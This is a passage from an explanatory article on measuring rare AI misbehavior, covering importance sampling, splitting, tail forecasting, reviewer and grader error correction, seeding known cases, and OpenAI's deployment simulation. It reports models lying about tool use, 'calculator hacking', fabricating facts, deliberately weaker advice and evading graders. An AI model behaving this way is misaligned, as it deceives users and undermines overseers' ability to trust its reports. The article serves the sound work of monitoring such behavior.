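Their most useful finding is that ordinary rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. They had an AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. If users chose each of the 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.01, more than 80,000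 times the original. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless as an estimate for the question across all its wordings.

Yang and colleagues tried to estimate how often much rarer events occur. They trained the altered model in small steps toward the event and penalized it for moving too far from the original. The method needs a training signal related to the failure, but not examples of the failure, which might be impossible to collect.

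That signal can cause under-coverage too. Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Rewarding every delete command wastes samples on harmless attempts. But if the signal rewards only one particular command, it could leave out other ways of deleting the data, and the estimate would probably be too low.

Yang and colleagues tested their method mostly on artificial events, such as whether a given token appears in a short text, so that they would know the true probabilities. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 350 samples from GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 percent of the time, while direct sampling needed about 87 million. The method used more than 800 times less computing than direct sampling, including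 the computing needed to train the altered model.

For common events, the training uses more computing than it saves. One event, three common words appearing in a set order, had a probability of 0.26 percent. The method needed 96 samples instead of 1,156, but it used about 59 times as much computing in total. Among events that required several words, it saved computing only when the probability was well below one in 10,000.

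Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Long responses are also a problem because the weight is a product over every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1 percent at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Neither result shows that the methods work on agent tasks that last for hours.

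### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged and sample more continuations of responses that seem to be heading toward a failure. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance, it might be possible to divide the path to it into six stages, where one in ten of the responses that reach each stage pass it. The program copies the responses that pass a stage and continues each copy from there, so it doesn't need a single attempt to pass all six stages by chance.

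Liu and colleagues use a version called Weighted Ensemble sampling, which physicists developed to simulate molecules:

1. The program starts a fixed number of responses, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. The original model writes the next part of each response.
3. The program groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. It copies responses in small groups and drops some in large ones, until each group has about the same number. Each group's total weight stays the same and is divided equally among its members.
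5. It repeats the writing and regrouping until the responses are complete, then adds up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them look likely to become harmful. The program turns these four into 50 copies that share a weight of 0.04, so each counts as 0.0008. It reduces the other 96 to 50 that share a weight of 0.96, so each counts as 0.0192. If five of the suspicious copies become harmful and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harmful responses is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4 percent. Without the copying, only four suspicious responses would have continued, and if each had a 10 percent chance of becoming harmful, there would be a 66 percent chance that none did.

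The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it noisy. In the example, one harmful response from the unsuspicious group would add 0.0192 to the estimate, nearly five times its original value.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the chance of a toxic story was about one in 80,000. Their best grouping, which used the model's internal state early in the story and the toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was even worse. The toxicity score alone probably did poorly because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end.

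Even the best estimates varied between runs by more than their own average, so a developer shouldn't rely on one run. Repeating the whole procedure several times would show how much the estimates vary. The researchers also report that their best groupings came closer to the true rate than altered-model methods did. That comparison is uncertain because their figure for the true rate came from only about 13 toxic stories.

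Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure broadens, as often happens when developers refine their categories. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the true probability from about 0.004 percent to 0.029 percent. They then estimated the new probability from the old samples. Estimates from altered models were about 60 percent too low, because those models rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. The splitting estimates that used the model's internal state were within about 2 percent of the true value.

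### Choosing how to score the estimates

Researchers compare these methods on events whose probabilities they already know, and which method ranks best can depend on the score they use. A common score is the squared relative error, which gives a penalty of 81 to an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 to one a hundred times too high. But an estimate of zero gets a penalty of only 1, so a method that nearly always misses the failure can look good.

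Yang and colleagues saw this happen. One method seemed to improve most over direct sampling on one of the rarest events, with a probability near one in 10 billion, but its estimates for that event were the worst. They were mostly too low, which the score barely penalized. Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the number of powers of ten between an estimate and the truth, counting an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and report the error that 95 percent of runs stay within.

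Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, let the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, their penalty is based on

∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *q* to *p*.

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. If *α* is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. If *α* is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times the penalty for the overestimate.

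They applied this to rare inputs, estimating how often random text would make a tiny model choose a particular next token. Their splitting method was less biased than an older method that tends to overestimate. It generally did as well or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized much more. Methods that searched directly for suitable inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero.

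A developer deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare enough to accept should use a score that penalizes underestimates heavily, and should choose that score before comparing methods so that it can't pick one that favors the method it already prefers.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

A developer may test a thousand queries before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst of those later queries is to produce a given failure. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the failure, then extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities to the larger number of queries.

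The trend is a straight line if one plots log(−log *p*) against log *n*, where *p* is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
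| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. A test in which no query has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure can therefore predict a serious problem at a larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on queries that an AI model had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the worst query for these substances, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

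Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and looked for a telling keyword, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5.

The worst query's probability of failure also differs from the misbehavior rate, which is an average over all queries. One query with a one-in-60 chance of failure adds less than 0.00002 percentage points to the average over 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 samples were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

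The method assumes that the straight line continues and that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A developer can test the first assumption by forecasting from 1,000 queries and checking the result on 10,000 before trusting a forecast for a million. If the forecast changes a lot with a different set of 1,000 queries, it depends too much on which ten queries happened to be the worst. The second assumption fails if attackers change their queries after seeing how the model responds. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help detect such a change.

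### When adversarial search can measure a rate

Ordinary red-team success rates don't give the failure rate in deployment, because nobody knows how often users send prompts like the red team's. Using an altered model is also a deliberate search for failures, but the program can calculate exactly how likely the original model was to give each response, so it can count each failure at its true probability.

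This works for inputs only if every possible input has an assigned probability. Parulekar and Liu's random texts meet this condition because a program draws each token independently, but real users don't write that way. Angell and colleagues propose building a model of ordinary users' prompts instead. Any rate estimated with that model would apply to the simulated users, so its accuracy for real users would depend on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

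A developer can avoid simulating users by drawing real conversations at random, using an altered model to estimate the probability of failure in each one, and averaging the results. If every conversation has the same one-in-10-million chance of failure, a few hundred conversations are enough. But if all the failures come from one unusual conversation in 10 million, the sample will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be close to zero. An average that comes mostly from one or two conversations is a warning sign, because the rest of the traffic probably contains others that are rarer and worse.

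None of these methods can estimate how often a model fails in situations missing from the data. If a developer is about to let its model make bank payments for the first time, past conversations contain no payments to rerun, and the trend among the worst old queries can't be used to predict failures on the new ones. How often the model will misuse the payment tool depends partly on what users ask it to pay for, and nobody has records of those requests yet.

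## Correcting for misbehavior that reviewers miss

Random sampling gives an accurate rate only if reviewers recognize the misbehavior in the conversations they read. Suppose 10,000 random conversations contain 25 bad ones (0.25 percent), and reviewers recognize 60 percent of them. They will find 15 and report a rate of 0.15 percent. Reading more conversations won't correct this, and neither will Horvitz-Thompson weighting, because it counts only the cases reviewers label as bad.

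False alarms, by contrast, raise the reported rate. If the same reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as bad, they will add about 10 cases to the 15 and report 0.25 percent, which matches the true rate only by chance. If the true rate then doubles, they will find 30 real cases and the same 10 false ones, so the reported rate will rise by only 60 percent.

### How the IRS scales up what its examiners find

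Some tax examiners find more unreported income than others. The IRS uses these differences to estimate how much its research audits miss, with a technique called detection-controlled estimation. As GAO describes it, a statistical model compares examiners' results on the same tax return item, such as business income, while controlling for other factors. Each examiner generally must have audited the item at least 15 times. The model then estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found, and the IRS raises the detected amounts accordingly.

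For 2014 to 2016, this correction raised the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The estimate for sole proprietors, who are the only owners of unincorporated businesses, rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. The total increase of $133 billion, none of which examiners found, is more than a quarter of the $496 billion tax gap.

IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the technique overestimates or underestimates noncompliance. It underestimates noncompliance if even the best examiners miss some kinds of violation, as they likely do with offshore accounts and partnerships. It could overestimate noncompliance if examiners report violations that aren't real. An examiner who wrongly disallows many deductions can look like the best one, and the model would then scale up other examiners' results to match those mistakes.

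A small IRS pilot suggests that shared blind spots are a concern. Examiners from the division that does the research audits and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers independently reviewed the same sample of returns reporting more than $30 million in income. According to GAO, the initial results showed that the specialists generally identified different potential problems. These were only potential problems, so the pilot doesn't show how much tax goes undetected. But if the usual examiners generally miss what the specialists notice, the IRS's adjustment doesn't account for it either.

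The adjustment is hard to check because the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice. GAO recommended that the agency investigate why examiners miss things, for instance by testing whether experience or pay grade explains the differences between them. Officials in the division that employs the examiners were unfamiliar with the technique, so its results weren't improving the examiners' training. The cuts to the random sample are another difficulty because fewer examiners will have 15 comparable audits.

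An AI developer could copy the method by giving each reviewer a separate random sample, but small counts can be misleading. Suppose three reviewers read 10,000 conversations each and find 24, 18 and 12 that contain misbehavior. Raising every count to 24 increases the estimated rate from 0.18 to 0.24 percent. Yet three equally skilled reviewers would differ at least this much by chance about one time in seven. If each finds 18 on average, the highest of the three counts will average nearly 22, so raising the others to match it would exaggerate the rate by about 20 percent.

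### Reading the same conversations twice

A developer can do what the IRS can't and have two people inspect the same case. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 10,000 conversations. The first finds 20 bad ones, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore caught 12 of the second's 15, or 80 percent. If the first reviewer also caught 80 percent of all the bad conversations, there must be 25 of them:

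(20 × 15)/12 = 25.

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Together the two reviewers found 23 different bad conversations, so the estimate implies that there were two more that neither found.

The reviewers should settle their disagreements before doing this calculation, because a false alarm by one looks like a miss by the other. If the first reviewer's list had included five false alarms as well as the 20 real cases, the estimate would have been 31.

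The calculation also assumes that a conversation one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. If the sample contains ten more bad conversations that neither reviewer could have recognized, the counts are still 20, 15 and 12 and the estimate is still 25, but the true number is 35. Reviewers who learned from the same examples will tend to miss the same things, as will two graders built on the same model. Pairing a general reviewer with a specialist, such as a security engineer for coding tasks, should make shared misses less common.

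### How assumptions about undetected cases widen a range

When nobody has measured how much misbehavior reviewers miss, an analyst can only assume a range. Suppose reviewers find 20 bad conversations in 10,000 and believe they catch between 40 and 80 percent of them. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, even before allowing for chance. Reading ten times as many conversations would reduce the chance error but leave the top of the range at twice the bottom. A developer who will withdraw an update at 0.5 percent would do better to use some of that effort to measure how much the reviewers miss.

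GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) shows how wide such ranges can be. It estimates that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, so the top of the range is 2.6 times the bottom. The estimate combines data on fraud cases handled by the IRS, potential fraud within the tax gap, and tax evasion in the shadow economy, meaning legal business that people deliberately hide from the government. It covers both detected and undetected fraud, according to GAO's blog post *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year*.

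GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, as it had for an earlier estimate of fraud against government spending. The Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* explains that in this method, each uncertain input gets a range of possible values. A program picks a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see which totals are common.

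The tax fraud range depends partly on assumptions about undetected fraud, but they don't explain its whole width. For example, the IRS also lacks the data to clearly separate deliberate evasion, which is fraud, from honest mistakes. The earlier estimate, in GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), ranged from $233 billion to $521 billion a year, partly because conditions were riskier at some times during the period than at others. GAO acknowledged that the result was sensitive to its assumptions, and the White House's budget office disagreed with the estimate.

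A developer who publishes such a range should state the assumed detection rates beside it. Readers who think reviewers catch more or less of the misbehavior than that can then calculate their own range.

### Correcting for a grader's error rates

Graders also miss cases and raise false alarms, but because they can label millions of conversations, their errors are easier to measure. Sensitivity is the share of bad conversations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate, the share of all conversations that the grader flags, consists of real cases and false alarms:

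flagged rate = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the misbehavior rate gives

rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent labels the invented population of a million conversations, of which 2,495 are bad. It flags 1,996 of the bad ones and about 998 harmless ones, for a flagged rate of 0.299 percent. The formula turns this into 0.25 percent, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on knowing the specificity:

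| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.31% |
| 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 99.8% | 0.125% |
| 99.7% | slightly below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity halves the corrected rate. Harmless conversations outnumber bad ones by about 400 to 1, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces about as many flags as the misbehavior itself. The sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 70 percent instead of 80 raises the corrected rate only from 0.25 to 0.29 percent.

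Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let *θ* be the corrected rate, *p* the flagged rate among *n* conversations, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known bad conversations, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ known harmless ones. The variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

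When misbehavior is rare, *θ*² is tiny and (1 − *θ*)² is nearly 1, so most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. In the example, people would have to label about 6,300 harmless conversations to bring that part of the standard error down to 0.05 percentage points. They could get the same standard error by reading 10,000 random conversations and ignoring the grader, so using the grader reduces the labeling only modestly.

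Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly, assuming that the grader can label as many cases as necessary. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. Misbehavior rates are usually far below 6 percent. By their condition, the correction would reduce the variance by about 12 percent for the invented grader. With a true specificity of 99.8 percent, it would increase the variance by about 50 percent.

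Their tests show that the correction removes bias. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, 95 percent confidence intervals based on raw grader labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two AI models answered better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the estimated win rates of six models closer to the true rates, and the intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials.

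However, those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Winning a comparison is also much more common than most misbehavior, so these tests provide little evidence about how well a developer could measure a rate of one in 400.

The choice of labeled examples can also spoil the correction. If reviewers find known bad conversations only by reading what the grader flagged, the grader's measured sensitivity will be 100 percent, because the examples include none of its misses. Red-team conversations avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder to recognize than misbehavior in ordinary traffic.

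### Having experts check a random subset

In prediction-powered inference, the grader labels every conversation and experts label a random subset. The analyst then corrects the grader's total using the average difference between the two sets of labels on that subset, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. This is the simplest form of the doubly robust estimate, in which experts are equally likely to label any conversation.

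Suppose experts read 10,000 of the million conversations and find 25 bad ones. The grader flagged 20 of these and missed 5, but it also flagged 10 harmless conversations. It therefore flagged 30 conversations in this subset, five more than were actually bad, which is an excess of 0.05 percent of the subset. Subtracting this from the overall flagged rate of 0.299 percent gives a corrected estimate of 0.249 percent.

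With a poor grader, however, the result can be less precise than the experts' labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the grader's labels a weight *λ*:

estimate = experts' rate + *λ* × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the subset).

If *λ* is 1, this is the plain correction, and if *λ* is 0, the grader has no effect. The analyst chooses the value that gives the smallest variance. For a grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 10,000 expert reviews, the standard errors in percentage points are:

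| Specificity | Experts alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 99.8% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 99.2% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The last row describes a grader close to the original invented one, which flags 10,000 conversations and is right about a fifth of them. The best weight for its labels is about 0.2. But a developer with that grader could do better by using the Neyman split to divide the experts' readings between flagged and unflagged conversations. The same number of readings, 10,000, would then give a standard error of 0.026 points.

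Experts must draw their subset at random from the traffic they want to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the plain correction becomes biased if the labeled set has a different misbehavior rate from the traffic. If the labeled set were a training set in which half the conversations are bad, the estimate in the example would be about 10 percent instead of 0.25 percent. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still give the right answer, as long as the grader's error rates were the same in the labeled set and the traffic.

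### Reusing error rates from another model

Assuming that last condition can distort comparisons between models, though it would let a developer measure the grader's error rates once and apply them to every new model. Suppose a new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one, but its writing style lowers the grader's specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. The flagged rate rises to 0.4 percent, and a correction based on the old error rates gives 0.37 percent, which makes the new model appear about 50 percent worse than the old one.

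Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, and AI judges labeled the answers as correct or incorrect. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that difference were:

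| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Only PPI++ clearly favored the right model, but its estimate of the difference was about three times too large, and its interval just missed the true value.

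The judge was the main problem. Fiedler measures judge quality by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that guesses has a *J* of 0. In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the rates.

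The error was harder to foresee on the math questions, where *J* was moderate for both models and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value.

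Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with confidence intervals, and the difference in *J* when comparing models. This requires labels for each model, so it gives up some of the labeling work saved by assuming shared error rates. When *J* is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favorable result.

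For a new release, labeling a fresh random subset and applying PPI++ is therefore safer. The sensitivity and specificity formula is more useful when the labeled examples come from a collection with a different misbehavior rate and a check has shown that the grader has similar error rates on that collection and the new release.

### Misbehavior that leaves no trace

These corrections assume that the experts' labels are correct. If the experts miss the same misbehavior as the grader, their labels will match the grader's, and the corrections won't account for what both missed.

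Suppose a model says it has checked all 40 pages of a contract when it has checked only 20. If the record contains only the user's request and the model's reply, the lie may look identical to an honest answer, and using better reviewers or rereading the conversation won't help.

Reviewers might catch more misbehavior if they had a fuller record of the model's work. A log of the files the model opened, for example, would let them compare what it did with what it said it did. Tax agencies similarly compare a return with an employer's report of wages. Developers can also repeat some of the work, for instance by running the tests that a model says its code passed.

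But some deception may leave no sign in the record. A model that deliberately gives weaker advice than it could may produce the same text as a model that can do no better. To tell the two apart, reviewers would need evidence from outside the conversation about the model's abilities or internal workings. Without it, a random review measures only the misbehavior that reviewers can recognize from the record, and the developer should say so when publishing the rate.

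### Planting known cases

Developers can test their reviewers by seeding, which means mixing known bad conversations into the review queue without telling reviewers which they are. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of their sensitivity. If they catch 80 of 100 planted cases, their sensitivity is probably between about 71 and 87 percent. If they also find 20 real cases, the estimated total in the sample is 25, with a range of 23 to 28 from the uncertainty about sensitivity alone. The misbehavior rate should exclude the planted cases.

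The planted cases should resemble the real ones, which is difficult because somebody had to recognize each one before planting it. Suppose a sample contains 15 bad conversations of a familiar kind, of which reviewers catch 80 percent, and 10 of an unfamiliar kind, of which they catch 20 percent. They will find 14 of the 25. If all the planted cases are familiar ones, the measured sensitivity will be 80 percent, and dividing 14 by 0.8 will give a corrected total of 17.5 instead of 25.

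Old cases have the same weakness, especially if training has since taught the model to evade the grader. Planting too many cases can also make reviewers more alert than usual. For example, adding 100 to a sample with 25 real ones makes bad conversations five times as common. Spreading the planted cases over several months makes this effect less likely. Reviewers may also learn to spot artificial examples by their style.

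A better way to make planted cases is to secretly instruct a model to misbehave, for example by pretending to have run a test, and remove the instructions from the record before review. The developer knows what the model was told to do and can check that it complied, so nobody has to detect the lie by reading the conversation. These cases can reveal kinds of deception that every reviewer misses. They still cover only the deceptions that the developer thought of, and a model may lie less skillfully when told to than it would on its own.

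## Predicting misbehavior rates before a model is released

A new model has no deployment traffic until its developer releases it, and by then its misbehavior already affects users. The model it will replace has plenty of traffic, so OpenAI takes real conversations with the old model, has the new one write the next reply, and counts how often that reply contains misbehavior. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

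### How the forecast works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions for the AI grader that labels each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
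5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the sample resembles a research audit. It can reveal misbehavior that the old model never showed. For example, suppose a user asked for a train time and the old model looked it up. Given the same request, the new model may claim to have looked it up when it hasn't, and the grader can count that as misbehavior.

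The simulation covers only one reply, so everything earlier in the conversation comes from the old model and a user reacting to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

The last step lets anyone with the data check the forecast. But it can't reveal grader errors, because the same errors affect both the forecast and the outcome.

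The study covers the reasoning versions of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of its 1.3 million conversations are with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 are with each of the other models. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy interactions, such as harassment, and nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

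OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that simulating deployment can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Measuring rarer failures requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

The search for new misbehavior has had one success so far. An automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found "calculator hacking", a behavior new to that model in which it uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release. But this was an easy test, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behavior in the study.

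An audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about one in 35,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behavior that appears at least ten times, and one success isn't enough to establish that.

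### Random conversations against known failures

OpenAI also tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are also real conversations but were chosen because earlier models had responded badly. Testing on these prompts is much like an operational audit, while deployment simulation is like a research audit. Comparing the results of both methods with the rates measured after release is the closest available test in AI of the lesson from tax audits.

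As with tax audits, misbehavior rates can be much higher in targeted tests than in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8 percent of the challenging prompts about harassment. OpenAI estimated that 0.056 percent of the model's replies in ordinary conversations would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower.

Deployment simulation was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the nine categories that have challenging prompts, which gave 27 changes to predict across the three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 20 of them and the challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). With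 the other categories included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of these larger changes.

The difference between 92 and 54 percent comes from five cases. Three of these are about extremism, where none of the four models failed any challenging prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change each time, while the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

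The other two cases are about help with violent crime. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model can improve on the requests that most users send even if it does worse on the old hard cases.

Williams and colleagues also tried to turn the challenging-prompt results into rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating the three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their real rates, with both on logarithmic scales. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. This method doesn't require knowing how common each prompt is in ordinary traffic, but three points are very few for fitting a line.

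Deployment simulation gave the better estimate in 6 of the 9 categories and did especially well on nonviolent crime. GPT-5.4 failed none of those challenging prompts, so the line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

The statistical evidence for this advantage is weaker than it first looks. On March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, the team registered forecasts that did better than the challenging prompts, but not significantly (*p* = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was public by then, but the team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day. This time the advantage was significant (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and fixed a mistake that had made the challenging prompts seem worse than they were, which raised *p* to 0.047. Williams and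 colleagues accept that the corrected result doesn't count as confirmation.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of random selection. The graders used for the simulation forecasts later measured the outcomes too, which gave those forecasts another advantage that the challenging-prompt scores may not have had.

### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average (*p* = 0.66). The median error was about 1.5-fold for both. These are some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

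| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is a useful warning for a developer. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low.

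Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. Its estimate was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is of limited help to a developer, who can't know before release which categories will change that much. The 92 percent figure for direction has the same limitation.

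Across all three releases, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence for the method because some categories of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation.

A developer can sometimes improve the forecast by running the simulation on both the old model and the new one. If the simulated environment lowers both rates by the same factor, their ratio will still be right. For hateful content, the simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 76 percent. Applying that rise to GPT-5.2's measured rate of 17.9 gives about 31, which is closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 39.0 than either the direct forecast or the old rate. The same calculation does worse for sexual content, giving about 81 when the real rate was 110 and both simpler forecasts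 were around 90.

OpenAI now makes this kind of comparison in its system card for GPT-5.6, a later model. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, would misrepresent its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. It tested each category at the 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten of the categories with no real change would still appear to change.

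### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by simulating GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. The difference between this second result and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the environment, since the conversations are the same. The difference between the two simulated rates shows the effect of the change in what users sent.

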